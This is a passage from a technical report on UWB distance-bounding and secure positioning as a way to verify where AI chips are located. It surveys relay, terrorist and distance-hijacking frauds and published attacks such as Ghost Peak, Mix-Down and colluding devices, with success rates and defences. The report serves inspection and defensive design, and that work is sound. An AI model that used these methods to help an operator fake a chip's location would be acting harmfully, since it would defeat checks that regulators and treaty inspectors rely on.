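Radio noise makes things worse for the verifier. If noise corrupts 2% of the replies, an honest device gets all 64 right only 27% of the time. Hancke and Kuhn therefore let the verifier accept a prover that gets at least *k* of the *n* replies right. An attacker's chance is then the sum, for *i* from *k* to *n*, of

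C(*n*, *i*) × (3/4)ⁱ × (1/4)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* rounds out of *n*. If the verifier tolerates four wrong replies out of 64, the honest device passes 99% of the time, but the attacker's chance rises from 1 in 99 million to about 1 in 10,000. More rounds can bring it back down.

### Who cheats whom

The standard names for the frauds are not very informative. The definitions below follow *Security of Distance-Bounding*, a survey of the field by Avoine, Bingöl and colleagues.

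| Fraud | Who cheats | How the verifier is misled |
|---|---|---|
| Distance fraud | A distant prover, without help from anyone near the verifier | The prover makes itself seem near |
| Mafia fraud (relay attack) | An outsider, who deceives the honest prover too | The outsider stands between the verifier and a distant prover and makes the prover seem near |
| Terrorist fraud | A distant prover and an accomplice near the verifier | The prover helps the accomplice pass the test once, without giving it any advantage in later attempts |
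| Distance hijacking | A distant prover, who exploits honest provers near the verifier | The distant prover takes credit for an honest prover's nearness |

Mafia fraud goes back to a chess puzzle. In 1976 John Conway described how a beginner could play two grandmasters by post and forward each one's moves to the other. The beginner would either win one game or draw both, without understanding chess. In the same way, a relay can forward messages between a door reader and an access card in somebody's pocket. Encryption and signatures don't stop the relay, because every message it forwards is genuine. Avoine and colleagues describe a working relay of this sort with a range of 50 metres, as well as demonstrations against bank cards and car keys.

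Measuring time of flight helps against relays. Suppose an honest chip is 500 metres from the anchor and the operator puts a relay right beside the anchor. The challenge still has to travel to the chip, and the reply has to come back. No route is shorter than the straight line, and the relay's electronics add some delay, so the anchor will measure at least 500 metres. Singh, Leu and Capkun (2019), in *UWB with Pulse Reordering*, conclude that any time-of-flight system is inherently resistant to a plain relay, however good the relay is. Systems that judge distance by signal strength don't have this protection, since a relay can amplify the signal.

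This argument requires a signal that travels at nearly the speed of light. If the verifier timed sound waves, an attacker could relay them by radio and gain time. The argument also requires the verifier to know how long the chip takes to answer. If the verifier subtracts a microsecond for processing but the chip answers at once, a relay can make the chip appear 150 metres closer than it is. Finally, the receiver must identify the arrival time correctly, which attacks on the signal can prevent.

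### Which protocols resist which frauds

Neither of the protocols above resists terrorist fraud. In Hancke and Kuhn's protocol, a dishonest prover can give its accomplice both lists before the timed part begins. The accomplice then answers every challenge correctly and on time, and learns nothing about the key. In Brands and Chaum's protocol, the prover can hand over the bits *m*₁ to *m*ₙ and sign the results afterwards. Hancke and Kuhn state that their protocol assumes no nearby accomplice.

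The table shows the success rates, assuming no noise, of the best attacks known to Boureanu, Mitrokotsa and Vaudenay in *Towards Secure Distance Bounding*. Their fraud categories are slightly broader than the traditional ones. In the last column, *v* is the number of key bits that the prover withholds from its accomplice.

| Protocol | Distance fraud | Mafia fraud | Terrorist fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
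| Brands and Chaum | (1/2)ⁿ | (1/2)ⁿ | 1 |
| Hancke and Kuhn | (3/4)ⁿ | (3/4)ⁿ | 1 |
| Bussard and Bagga | 1 | (1/2)ⁿ | 1 |
| Reid and others | (3/4)ⁿ | (3/4)ⁿ or 1 | (3/4)ᵛ |
| Swiss-Knife | (3/4)ⁿ | (1/2)ⁿ | (3/4)ᵛ |
| SKI | (3/4)ⁿ | (2/3)ⁿ | (5/6)ⁿ |

Several of these protocols were meant to prevent terrorist fraud, but some of them failed. Reid and others calculated the second list by combining the first with the secret key, so a prover that handed over both lists would also give away the key. But this let an outsider recover the key bit by bit, by altering challenges and watching whether the verifier still accepted. Bussard and Bagga's design also had proofs of its resistance, but later attacks defeated it. Boureanu and colleagues put the success rate of those attacks at 100%, while Avoine and colleagues describe one that works half the time and another that does somewhat better. Any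 of these rates is high enough to make the protocol useless against those frauds.

Boureanu and colleagues also found a gap in the security proofs for several protocols, including Hancke and Kuhn's. The proofs assumed that any pseudorandom function would suffice. Boureanu and colleagues constructed functions that meet the usual definition but produce identical lists when the prover chooses one particular nonce. A dishonest prover could then send every reply early. The finding invalidates the proofs, but nobody would choose such a function by accident, and the finding doesn't show that a system with an ordinary function is insecure.

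A related weakness exists even with an ordinary function. Avoine and colleagues point out that a prover with full control of its own hardware may have time to try many nonces before the timed part starts and pick one that makes the two lists unusually similar. By their formula, a prover that could try a million nonces would pass 64 rounds of Hancke and Kuhn's protocol about once in 7,000 attempts, compared with once in 99 million if it couldn't choose. Boureanu and colleagues' remedy is to have the verifier choose the lists and send them encrypted.

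Boureanu and colleagues' own protocol, SKI, includes this remedy. It has three possible challenges instead of two, and the correct reply to the third combines the other two replies with a bit derived from the key. An accomplice who knows the replies to two of the challenges can't work out the key, and will get only 5/6 of the rounds right on average. The chance of getting all of 64 rounds right is about 1 in 117,000. Boureanu and colleagues proved that SKI resists all the frauds in their model, provided that the pseudorandom function meets a stricter condition and noise spoils fewer than one round in six. They knew of no earlier protocol that did.

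Distance hijacking affects a different set of protocols. In Brands and Chaum's protocol, a distant cheating device can let an honest device near the verifier handle the timed part, then sign the results under its own name. This attack fails against Hancke and Kuhn's protocol because the correct replies depend on the key of the prover being tested, and the honest device has a different key.

Software can now search for some of these flaws. *Symbolic Verification of Distance-Bounding Protocols* reports an automated proof that Hancke and Kuhn's protocol is secure, along with attacks on two of three versions of PaySafe, a contactless payment protocol. Such tools treat the cryptography as perfect, so they are better at finding logical errors than at estimating the odds of a lucky guess. Terrorist fraud has no agreed definition to check protocols against. Avoine and colleagues found that researchers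 had proposed several definitions, some probably too strict for any protocol to meet, and that nobody had formally compared the main models.

### Car thieves and data-centre operators

Most work on secure UWB ranging aims to stop thieves, such as car thieves. A car's owner has no reason to make the key seem closer than it is. The attacker is a stranger who can intercept and transmit radio signals but doesn't have the secret inside the key. Singh and colleagues say their method protects "two mutually trusted devices" that share a secret. Hancke and Kuhn do allow for a dishonest prover, but they assume that an attacker can reach the shared secret key only through the radio interface.

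When a government wants to check the location of AI chips, the operator holding the prover may be the attacker. The operator owns the chip, supplies its power, can take it apart in private, and has a motive to make an absent chip seem present. A method that works well against car thieves may therefore offer no protection here if it depends on the car key's owner being honest.

Avoine and colleagues distinguish two models of the prover. In the black-box model, the person who holds the device can't observe or change what happens inside it. In the white-box model, that person has complete access to the algorithm and controls the conditions in which it runs.

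If an accelerator and its radio really are a black box, the operator is in much the same position as an outside thief. The operator can put a relay in the declared hall and keep the chip elsewhere, but can't extract the chip's response lists in advance or make it answer early. Avoine and colleagues treat terrorist fraud as equivalent to mafia fraud in this model. Hancke and Kuhn's protocol would then give the operator a (3/4)ⁿ chance of passing n rounds, whereas a white-box prover with an accomplice can defeat it every time.

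For AI chips, whether the operator can extract the long-term key probably matters more than whether the protocol resists terrorist fraud. Protocols that resist terrorist fraud rely on the prover's reluctance to give its accomplice that key. An employee who wants a friend to open a door once, but not every day, has reason to be reluctant. An operator who owns both the chip and the accomplice device does not. If the operator can extract the key, it could put a copy in a device in the declared hall. No distance-bounding protocol can detect this, because a device with the right key really is nearby.

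Distance hijacking is a realistic concern because a declared hall could contain thousands of unmodified chips that follow the protocol correctly. An operator with other chips abroad would have a reason to pass off replies from the chips in the hall as replies from the ones abroad. The verifier therefore needs a protocol in which one chip's replies can't count for another, even when the same company owns both.

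A treaty inspector would also want to convince other people that the measured distance is right. Hancke and Kuhn warn that their protocol proves nothing to anyone who doesn't trust the verifier, because the verifier has the same secret key and could have invented the replies. Brands and Chaum's protocol produces a signed list of challenges and replies, which the verifier couldn't forge. But the verifier still measures the reply times with its own clock, so a state accused of moving its chips could dispute the distance even if it accepted the signature.

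### From single bits to UWB messages

Commercial UWB radios send frames of many pulses rather than single bits, and longer messages give a dishonest prover more room to cheat. *So Near and Yet So Far* (Clulow, Hancke and colleagues, 2006) showed that several published protocols fail if the prover starts its reply early and guesses the first few bits. At a million bits per second, each bit lasts a microsecond, so a prover that guesses one bit correctly can start its reply a microsecond sooner and seem 150 metres closer.

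Clulow and colleagues recommended sending one very short symbol at a time, over a medium as fast as light, with a protocol that tolerates errors. Avoine and colleagues report a growing opinion that real systems can't fully meet these conditions. A radio that sends only one weak UWB pulse per bit also has a short range. Singh and colleagues argue that single-bit exchanges aren't necessary. In their design, the sender spreads each bit over several pulses and shuffles the pulses of different bits together in a secret order. They measured distances of up to 93 metres with a precision of 10 cm. However, their security analysis covers an attacker who doesn't know the secret order, which a dishonest prover would know.

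Another approach is distance commitment, which *A Novel Demodulation Scheme for Secure and Reliable UWB Distance Bounding* (2020) credits to Tippenhauer and others. The prover's reply begins with a preamble, a fixed and publicly known pattern that the verifier uses to find the arrival time. The secret part of the reply must follow at an agreed interval. If someone sends the preamble early to seem closer, they must also send the secret part early by the same amount, or the verifier will reject the reply.

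This arrangement also makes the receiver more secure. *Message Time of Arrival Codes* (2019) notes that the receiver has to search backwards for a weak direct signal only in the preamble. It can then check the secret part at one precise time, which avoids a search that an attacker could exploit and loses no precision. Such systems can be precise to 10 cm.

Distance commitment works against a dishonest prover only if the secret part of the reply depends on the challenge. Otherwise, the prover can calculate its whole reply in advance and send both the preamble and the secret part early, with the correct interval between them. The scrambled timestamp sequence in the current UWB standard has this weakness because both devices generate the secret pattern from a key they already share. The sequence can protect the arrival time from tampering by an outsider, but it doesn't force the prover to wait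 for a challenge.

Even when the reply depends on the challenge, the verifier has to allow for the time an honest device needs to process it. An operator with faster hardware can reply sooner and make the device appear closer than it is. In 2015, the fastest published radio that decoded each challenge before replying took just under 100 nanoseconds. It measured the distance to an honest device to within 7.5 cm, but a dishonest device that replied instantly could have appeared almost 15 metres closer than it was.

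The verifier can avoid this risk by not subtracting any processing time, but this makes the bound looser. With that radio, the bound for an honest device would be almost 15 metres more than its real distance, about the width of 25 server cabinets side by side.

*UWB-ED* (2019), a design for detecting attacks that make a device seem farther away, uses the term "distance commitment" in a second sense, to mean a first round of measurement that fixes an upper bound on the distance. The devices then exchange specially coded messages and look for traces of an earlier-arriving signal that an attacker tried to hide. This helps two honest devices detect an attacker's interference, but a dishonest prover can still make itself seem farther away by waiting before it replies.

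## Attacks on the ultra-wideband signal and what they achieved

In proofs about distance-bounding protocols, a bit arrives instantaneously, but a UWB message lasts far longer than its flight time. In one common setting, the secret part alone has 4,096 pulses about 16 nanoseconds apart and takes 66 microseconds to send, while the signal travels 10 metres in 33 nanoseconds. The receiver has to work out from this long pattern when the message began to arrive. If both devices estimate the arrival time 10 nanoseconds too early, the measured distance is 3 metres too short.

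An attacker can cause such an error without breaking any cryptography, because the receiver can get the arrival time wrong even when the message is genuine, the reply is correct and the key is still secret. To work well indoors, receivers must add up many weak pulses before deciding what they have received, search for a faint early copy of the signal in case an obstacle weakened the direct one, and correct for inaccurate clocks. Published attacks have exploited each of these steps.

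### Attacks on the older standard

Before 2020, UWB radios followed IEEE 802.15.4a, in which receivers timed a message by its preamble. The preamble is a public pattern, so an attacker could send it early. *Secure Ranging with IEEE 802.15.4z HRP UWB* (Luo, Kalkanli and colleagues, 2023) traces two further attacks on this standard to 2010 work by Flury, Poturalski and others.

One attack is early detection with late commitment, which works when a symbol lasts much longer than an attacker needs to recognise it. The attacker starts sending a copy of each symbol before knowing which symbol it is, using a beginning that fits any symbol. After recognising the real symbol from its first part, the attacker finishes the copy with the matching end. The receiver accepts the copy because it decodes each symbol as a whole. The time gained can't exceed the length of the symbol, so short symbols limit the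 attack.

In the Cicada attack, the attacker sends a steady train of pulses while the receiver is listening to the preamble, without copying or predicting the genuine signal. This can produce a small peak before the genuine one, and the receiver treats the early peak as a direct signal weakened by an obstacle. The original Cicada study was a simulation.

### The secret pulse pattern

IEEE 802.15.4z, published in 2020, added the scrambled timestamp sequence (STS) to stop such attacks. The two devices share a 128-bit key and use AES, a standard cipher, to turn the key and a counter into a new sequence of bits for every message. Each bit determines whether a pulse is positive or negative. The receiver calculates the same sequence and looks for it in the signal.

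An outsider without the key can't send the right pulses ahead of time. Reading each pulse and quickly resending it doesn't help much, because a pulse lasts only about 2 nanoseconds. Leu and colleagues calculate that this attack could shorten the measured distance by less than 60 cm.

The STS is optional, however. *Beyond Feasibility* (2026) lists four ways to build a message under 802.15.4z, one of which omits the STS. A radio can therefore comply with the standard and still send unprotected messages, so an inspector would have to check how it is configured.

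The standard also has two modes, which deal differently with the legal limit on average power.

| | Low-rate mode | High-rate mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pulses per second | Under 4 million | Over 62 million |
| Gap between pulses | Over 250 nanoseconds | Under 16 nanoseconds |
| Strength of each pulse | Receiver can detect it singly | Usually too weak to read singly |
| Chip makers | Microchip, Renesas | Apple, NXP, Qorvo |

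The high-rate mode is cheaper to build because the transmitter doesn't have to produce strong pulses. iPhones and Samsung phones use it, and in 2023 the FiRa Consortium, the industry body for UWB, certified only this mode.

### Why the high-rate mode is harder to prove secure

A signal travels 75 metres in the 250 nanoseconds between low-rate pulses, so indoors most reflections of one pulse have died away before the next arrives. The receiver can therefore check the pulses one by one. An attacker then has to guess them, and the odds of guessing correctly are fairly easy to calculate.

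High-rate pulses are sent about 16 nanoseconds apart, and a signal travels less than 5 metres in that time, so reflections of one pulse overlap with the next few. The receiver can't reliably read any single pulse and can only measure how well the whole sequence matches the expected one. A 4,096-bit sequence therefore doesn't give it 4,096 separate bits to check.

Suppose each correct pulse adds 1 to the match and each wrong one subtracts 1. The genuine signal scores 4,096. A random pattern of the same strength gets about half the pulses right and scores close to zero, typically between −64 and 64. The margin is smaller in practice because the receiver has to accept much lower peaks to avoid missing a weakened direct signal, and because the attacker can transmit more strongly than the honest device.

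Gou, Yu and Wu (2024), in *Resilient Random Time-hopping Reply against Distance Attacks in UWB Ranging*, give a bound for this. If *N* is the number of pulses, *x* the strength of the attacker's signal and *θ* the score at which the receiver accepts a peak, the chance that a random pattern produces a false peak at a given moment is at most

2 exp(−*θ*² / 2*x*²*N*).

Suppose a receiver accepts early peaks a tenth as high as the main one. If the attacker sends a random pattern as strong as the genuine signal, the bound on the chance of a false peak is about 1 in 390 million, but it rises to 1.2% if the attacker's pulses are twice as strong. The receiver also checks many moments, and each is another chance for a false peak.

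A higher threshold would make false peaks rarer but cause the receiver to miss more genuine signals. According to Leu and colleagues, simulations by Singh and others in 2021 had already suggested that it would be hard to make high-rate ranging both secure and reliable.

### Ghost Peak

The Ghost Peak experiments were the first to shorten the measured distance over the air between commercial chips using the high-rate mode with the STS. Leu and colleagues built each attacking device from a development board and a small controller, which together cost about $65, and placed one or two about 30 cm from the radios they attacked. The device had no keys and no access to either radio's internals. It transmitted a random pattern over a genuine message, and the receiver sometimes detected part of the resulting noise as an early copy of the signal.

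Each test ran for at least 15 minutes. To exclude ordinary errors, the researchers counted a reading as a success only if it was too short by more than twice the largest shortfall they saw in 100 seconds without an attack.

| Devices | Largest reduction | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone and iPhone | 12.45 m | 4.08% |
| iPhone and AirTag | 9.09 m | 4.25% |
| iPhone and HomePod mini | 9.01 m | 2.10% |
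| iPhone and NXP SR150 | 9.68 m | 2.15% |
| iPhone and NXP SR040 | 4.80 m | 1.87% |
| iPhone and Qorvo DWM3000 | 8.13 m | 3.09% |

At its most effective, the attack made devices 12 metres apart appear to be 0 metres apart. The maximum reduction in measured distance depended on which of the three messages in double-sided ranging the attacker disturbed. Making the second message seem to arrive early shortens both measured round trips, while an early third message shortens only one. With Apple's chip, the maximum reduction was about 10 metres for the second message, 5 for the third and 15 for both.

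A success rate of 4% is very high for a security system. Leu and colleagues compare it with typical targets for false acceptance, which are about 1 in a million for gates and 1 in 280 trillion for mobile payments. They conclude that the length of the STS does not show how secure a system is.

The attacker couldn't choose which readings would be shortened or by how much. The reductions were about the same whether the devices were 5 or 15 metres apart, so at 5 metres the chip sometimes reported a negative distance, which a verifier could reject at once.

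Apple's chip was the main weak point in most pairs, so the results don't show that chips from NXP and Qorvo are equally vulnerable by themselves. But one weak device was enough to corrupt the distance both devices reported. The researchers used the settings available to them, and because the manufacturers keep their checks secret, outsiders couldn't tell whether other settings would have resisted the attack.

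A device's settings can greatly affect whether an attack succeeds. Gou and colleagues ran 10,000 Ghost Peak attacks in each of two modes against devices with a Qorvo chip. The attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time in one mode and 60.67% of the time in the other, which uses predetermined codes.

### Defences against false early peaks

An inspector can measure the distance to a server for hours because the server stays where it is, whereas a car has to decide within a second whether to unlock. One of Apple's software frameworks already uses repeated measurements, passing on a reading only if it is within a metre of the median of the last 11, though it doesn't apply this filter to other companies' devices. If 4% of readings are false and the false readings occur independently, the chance that at least six out of 11 are false is about 1 in 630,000.

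Assuming that the readings are independent is generous to the inspector. In the iPhone test, the attack's success rate rose to 7.7% over one run of 300 readings, which would raise the chance of a false median to about 1 in 15,000. If the inspector took hundreds of readings instead of 11, an attack that usually fails would be very unlikely to make the median false. But taking the median would not help against the attack with a 60.67% success rate, because most of the readings would be false.

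Gou and colleagues' own defence varies the time before each reply. The Ghost Peak device has to transmit at the same time as the genuine message, which is easy if the reply always comes after the same interval. The two honest devices derive a changing delay from the counter they already share for the STS. With this change, none of 10,000 attacks succeeded in either mode, which suggests a true success rate below about 0.03%. The delay is secret only from outsiders, so this wouldn't stop anyone who controls one of the radios.

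Both defences leave the receiver unchanged. Luo and colleagues at Apple instead designed a receiver for the high-rate mode and proved a limit on how often it accepts a false early peak. When the receiver finds a possible arrival time, it tests that time as follows.

1. It estimates the reflections from the preamble, before the secret part of the message arrives.
2. For each secret pulse, it takes the signal recorded at the expected moment and subtracts the reflections of earlier pulses.
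3. It limits each result to between −1 and 1, however strong the signal was.
4. It multiplies each result by the expected sign of the pulse, adds up the products and divides the sum by √*N*.
5. It accepts the arrival time only if the answer is at least *γ*, a chosen threshold.

If the supposed arrival time is too early, nobody without the key can yet know the sign of the next pulse. Each product is as likely to be negative as positive, whatever the attacker sends. The limit in step 3 prevents a stronger signal from making a few lucky guesses outweigh the rest. The chance of accepting a false arrival time is at most exp(−*γ*²/2), which is about 1 in a million if *γ* is 5.3.

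A receiver can seem more accurate if it estimates reflections from the secret part of the signal, but in simulations by Luo and colleagues, an attacker could use that step to create a false peak at a chosen distance. The Ghost Peak attack could only create false peaks at random distances.

The new receiver still detected weak signals well. In a simulation with 8,192 pulses and a false acceptance rate of 1 in 280 trillion, it detected a direct signal with a hundredth of the noise power more than 99% of the time. This substantially weakens the claim that the high-rate mode can't be both secure and reliable. But the evidence is limited to a proof and simulations, with perfect synchronisation, and the proof doesn't cover chips that use a different receiver.

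Even this receiver can accept an arrival time that is slightly early. Luo and colleagues allow about 2.5 nanoseconds for the shape of the pulse and, with a fairly short STS, another 2.6 for a manipulated clock. If every message were early by the combined 5.1 nanoseconds, the measured distance would be about 1.5 metres too short.

The low-rate mode is another option. Distance commitment and secret pulse reordering both work with it, and Leu and colleagues consider its security easy to demonstrate. They knew of no consumer devices that used it, but an inspector buying dedicated equipment wouldn't be limited to the chips used in phones.

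### Manipulating the clocks

Single-sided ranging, which uses only two messages, must correct for the difference between the two devices' clocks. A device's crystal controls both its clock and its radio frequency, so the anchor can estimate the clock error from the frequency of the reply. Anliker, Camurati and Čapkun (2023), in *Time for Change*, showed that an attacker can use this correction to shorten the measured distance.

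In the Mix-Down attack by Anliker and colleagues, the anchor receives the tag's genuine reply at a slightly lower frequency. This makes the tag's clock appear slow, so the anchor overestimates how long the tag waited before replying and subtracts too much time. The STS doesn't prevent this, because the attack leaves the secret pattern intact. As with a real clock error, a change of 40 ppm shortens the measured distance by 6 metres per millisecond of reply delay. On commercial chips, the attack reduced a measured distance from 10 metres to 0.

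Repeating the measurement wouldn't expose this attack, because in principle it works every time. The attacker can also choose the size of the reduction, within the range of clock errors that the anchor accepts. Repeated readings could therefore consistently place a server in a particular wrong location.

Double-sided ranging prevents Mix-Down because it doesn't need the frequency-based correction. The Apple and Samsung devices that Anliker and colleagues examined use it by default. But one Qorvo positioning kit used single-sided ranging, which takes less power and time. Qorvo's software guide no longer recommended double-sided ranging for accuracy, and Anliker and colleagues found no manufacturer's public documentation that recommended either method for security. Using double-sided ranging is probably the cheapest precaution available to an inspector.

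Another attack, Stretch-and-Advance, can affect double-sided ranging too. The attacker sends an imitation of the secret pattern that starts early but runs slightly slower than the genuine one. The attacker must guess the beginning, but once the genuine pattern catches up, it can copy pulses it has already heard. A receiver that adapts to the attacker's clock may accept the partial match.

The gain grows with the length of the message. With the clock tolerances that Luo and colleagues assume, it is at most 80 nanoseconds per millisecond, or 2.6 nanoseconds for a secret pattern of 33 microseconds. Anliker and colleagues consider the attack negligible under 802.15.4z. But they calculated that it could shorten the measured distance by more than 90 metres under the proposal then being considered for the next standard, IEEE 802.15.4ab, which spreads a message over several milliseconds. They proposed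 a countermeasure for double-sided ranging and recommended it for the new standard.

### Longer distances and lost signals

Making a measured distance longer is easier than making it shorter, because the attacker doesn't have to predict any of the signal. They can replay the genuine signal late and disturb the original so that the receiver misses it. When *UWB-ED* was published in 2019, no existing ranging system was secure against this attack, and neither was the planned 802.15.4z.

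The *UWB-ED* design makes the original signal harder to hide. The sender gives its pulses random signs and puts them in secret positions, with gaps in between. Each pulse is too short for an attacker to read its sign and cancel it in time, so an attacker who tries to cancel a pulse has about an even chance of strengthening it. The receiver then checks whether the pulse positions contain more energy than the gaps. With suitable settings, an attacker's chance of success is below 0.016%.

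That result assumes the attacker can only add signals, not block them. An attacker who can put a metal sheet between the radios doesn't have to cancel any pulses. Blocking the signal would only loosen the upper limit on the server's distance, but it could make the server appear to be in the wrong cabinet.

Jamming prevents UWB devices from measuring a distance. Leu and colleagues found that they could easily do this by transmitting strongly at the right moment, although some organisations had advertised UWB as immune to jamming. Gou and colleagues cite a successful 2024 jamming attack by Yang and others that relied on the fixed interval between messages. Varying the interval should make such selective jamming harder, but it can't stop an attacker who transmits continuously.

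### The next standard

IEEE's *Task Group 4ab (TG4ab)* page lists the aims of the next amendment, including a stronger signal, help from a separate narrowband radio, and better accuracy and reliability for "high-integrity ranging". In the proposal that Anliker and colleagues studied, a message consists of short fragments a millisecond apart. The receiver uses some fragments to measure the arrival time and others to check that nobody has tampered with it.

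There were two candidates for the tamper check in 2023. One kept the existing STS, along with the uncertainty about how a receiver judges the match. The other sent each secret bit as a short burst of pulses, followed by a gap long enough for the receiver to read each bit separately. Anliker and colleagues thought the second was much more secure. Longer bursts are easier to read but give early-detection and late-commitment attacks more time to work, so the researchers chose four pulses, or 8 nanoseconds, as a compromise in their analysis.

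The amendment appears to be unfinished in early December 2026. The fourth draft passed the working group in January with 91.89% approval, according to a notice from the group's chair, Powell (2026). In the wider ballot that followed, 137 voters approved the draft, 34 opposed it, and voters submitted 386 comments (Powell, *WG15 SA Ballot Results (4ab, 4ac, 4ae, 6a)*, spring 2026). IEEE's *LMSC Consent Agenda* (2026) for July lists two other 802.15.4 amendments as finished, but not this one. IEEE's project plan calls for submitting the amendment for final approval in December 2026, and IoT Insider (2026) expected publication before the end of the year.

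Products that use 802.15.4ab will take longer to arrive. The FiRa Consortium announced that it would build features of the standard into its specifications (FiRa Consortium, 2025), and in October it released version 4.1 with an updated certification programme (FiRa Consortium, 2026). Certification could provide an independent way to test UWB chips against attack, which Leu and colleagues complained was missing in 2021. In 2025 and 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent test of whether the newest UWB chips resist Ghost Peak.

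The protected ranging mode in recent Wi-Fi standards also relies on a secret sequence and has a similar problem. *Secure Wi-Fi Ranging Today* (2026) reports that some settings make the sequence predictable. In simulations, an attacker who could predict even a short part of it shifted the measured distance substantially.

UWB now has well-developed defences, but there is much less evidence that anyone uses them. An inspector could insist on double-sided ranging, a fresh STS in every message, unpredictable reply times and many readings. Together, these should stop an outsider from repeating the attacks demonstrated so far. Whether the chip's receiver is secure against a better attack would still depend on its design, which the manufacturer may not disclose.

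### How far the attacks reach

The table compares the reductions with the 1.5 metres that remain possible under Luo and colleagues' proof.

| Source of the error | Distance shortened by | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ghost Peak | Up to 12.45 m | Measured, in about 2–4% of readings |
| Mix-Down | 10 m | Measured on commercial chips |
| Stretch-and-Advance | Over 90 m | Calculated for a 2023 proposal |
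| Allowances in the secure receiver | Up to 1.5 m | Limit from a proof |

Shortening the measured distance by 10 metres, the width of 16 server cabinets, can defeat a check on which cabinet a server is in, and often a check on which room. The 1.5 metres that Luo and colleagues allow is more than the width of two cabinets. A single distance measurement probably cannot verify individual cabinets if it must be secure against an attacker as well as accurate in everyday use.

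The attacks demonstrated on real chips shorten the measured distance by far less than the hundreds of metres that can separate neighbouring data centres. For the relayed chip 500 metres away in the earlier example, a 10-metre reduction would still leave a reading of at least 490 metres, and even the calculated 90-metre reduction would leave 410. Seoul and Qingdao are about 600 kilometres apart, so reductions of this size would make almost no difference between countries. To get a chip in another country past a UWB check, a smuggler would have to do something other than manipulate the pulses.

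## From several distances to a position

A distance bound from one anchor places a chip inside a circle around that anchor. To narrow the location down to a cabinet, an inspector has to combine distances from several anchors, a calculation called multilateration.

Suppose a hall has three anchors, at these positions in metres on the floor plan: A at (0, 0), B at (21, 0) and C at (0, 24). The measured distances to a tag are 13 metres from A, 20 from B and 13 from C. Each distance puts the tag, at (*x*, *y*), on a circle:

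*x*² + *y*² = 169

(*x* − 21)² + *y*² = 400

*x*² + (*y* − 24)² = 169

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 441 − 42*x* = 231, so *x* = 5. Subtracting it from the third gives 576 − 48*y* = 0, so *y* = 12. Because real measurements contain errors, the circles rarely meet at a single point, so software usually calculates the position that best fits all the distances.

False distances can also fit together well. If the tag at (5, 12) misreports its reply delays to produce distances of 15, 17 and 15 metres, the circles meet almost exactly at (9, 12), 4 metres from its true position. Cheating is even easier if the device calculates its own position from signals it receives, as a GPS receiver does. *Secure Positioning in Wireless Networks* (Čapkun and Hubaux, 2006) points out that such a device can lie about the result.

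### Verifiable multilateration

Čapkun and Hubaux solve this by measuring each distance with a distance-bounding protocol, so that the tag can make itself seem farther away but not closer. To appear at (9, 12), the tag has to seem 2 metres farther from A and C, which it can do by replying 13 nanoseconds late. But it also has to seem 3 metres closer to B, so it would have to answer B's challenge before receiving it.

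Faking any other position inside the triangle also requires shortening at least one distance. The line midway between the true and false positions, at right angles to the line joining them, separates the points closer to one from the points closer to the other. At least one anchor must be on the false position's side, because otherwise no part of the triangle would be on that side, and the false position is inside the triangle. That anchor is closer to the false position than to the true one, so its distance has to be shortened. This holds wherever the tag really is, so a tag outside the triangle can't appear to be inside it without shortening a distance either.

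The verifier first calculates the position that best fits the measured bounds. It accepts that position only if it passes two tests:

- The distance from each anchor to the calculated position matches the measured bound to within a set tolerance.
- The calculated position is inside a triangle of anchors.

The second test is needed because the guarantee doesn't cover positions outside the triangle. The point (−9, 12), beyond the hall's left-hand wall, is 15 metres from A, 32.3 from B and 15 from C. All three distances are longer than the true ones, so the tag could appear there just by delaying its replies. Anchors therefore have to surround the area the inspector wants to check.

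In three dimensions, the verifier needs at least four anchors, which form a triangular pyramid. If all the anchors are on the ceiling, they enclose no space, and a tag can seem lower than it is by replying late. The largest triangular pyramid that fits in a box-shaped hall fills only a third of it. Anchors in all eight corners would cover the whole hall if their signals could reach every rack.

### Measurement errors and blocked signals

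The tolerance in the first test allows some cheating. If the tag at (5, 12) adds 2 metres to its distances from A and C but not from B, the best fit is about (7.3, 12.7). That is 2.4 metres from the true position, or the width of four cabinets, yet the largest mismatch with a measured distance is only 1.5 metres.

Čapkun and Hubaux set the tolerance at three times the standard deviation of the calculated position. Using published measurements from an early UWB system, they estimated that standard deviation at less than 0.5 metres in the middle of a triangle and up to 1 metre near the anchors. They use a single tolerance for the whole area so that a cheating device can't get a looser one by changing its apparent position. With their figures, the tolerance would be about 3 metres, and the false position in the example would pass. They also treat the tolerance as the limit on how far a cheating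 device can shift its calculated position, but in the example any tolerance above 1.5 metres allows a shift of 2.4 metres.

Newer radios would allow a smaller tolerance with a clear line of sight. In a crowded hall, however, a blocked signal looks just like a deliberately delayed one, so a small tolerance would reject many servers that are where their operators say they are.

With only three anchors, the verifier can tell that something is wrong but often can't tell which distance is wrong. With more, it can calculate the position separately in each triangle of anchors and discard distances that don't agree with the rest. Extra anchors make the system more expensive, though, and *Secure Positioning in Wireless Sensor Networks through Enlargement Miscontrol Detection* (2016) describes the number of fixed anchors as a burden of existing secure methods.

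The guarantee also depends on how the system measures distance. Verifiable multilateration with ordinary two-way ranging protects against outside attackers but not against a dishonest tag. If an attack on the signal can shorten a reading, as Ghost Peak did, the geometric argument no longer applies to that reading.

### Several devices posing as one

Čapkun and Hubaux's guarantee assumes that the cheat controls a single device. If three devices can all identify themselves as the same chip, the cheat can put one next to each anchor. Each device can then imitate any longer distance by delaying its reply. Together they can make the chip appear anywhere in the triangle.

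Čapkun and Hubaux suggest making devices tamper-proof so that nobody can copy their keys, though they acknowledge that this has limits. Another option is to recognise each radio by small peculiarities in its signal, a technique that mobile-phone networks have used against cloned phones.

Chandran, Goyal and colleagues (2009) proved in *Position Based Cryptography* that if a device's position is its only credential, no protocol can securely verify that position against several cheating devices that work together.

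The theorem assumes that the honest device has no secret that the cheating devices lack. The verifiers may have unlimited computing power and a private channel between them. The cheating devices also have a private channel, can aim signals in chosen directions, and know the claimed position, but none of them is there. All signals travel at the speed of light.

The proof describes an attack that works against every protocol. For example, suppose no verifier is within 3 metres of the claimed position. The attacker places a cheating device for each verifier 3 metres from that position, on the straight line between the two. Each device receives its verifier's messages 10 nanoseconds before they would reach the claimed position, and forwards them to the other devices. The devices are at most 6 metres apart, so they all have the message within another 20 nanoseconds, 10 nanoseconds later than an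 honest device at the claimed position would. Each then works out the honest device's reply and sends it to its own verifier. The reply has 3 metres less to travel, which makes up for the delay, so it arrives exactly on time.

Stronger cryptography doesn't prevent this attack, because the cheats run the honest device's own program on the same messages, so they have nothing to break. Extra verifiers don't prevent it either, since the cheats need at most one device for each verifier.

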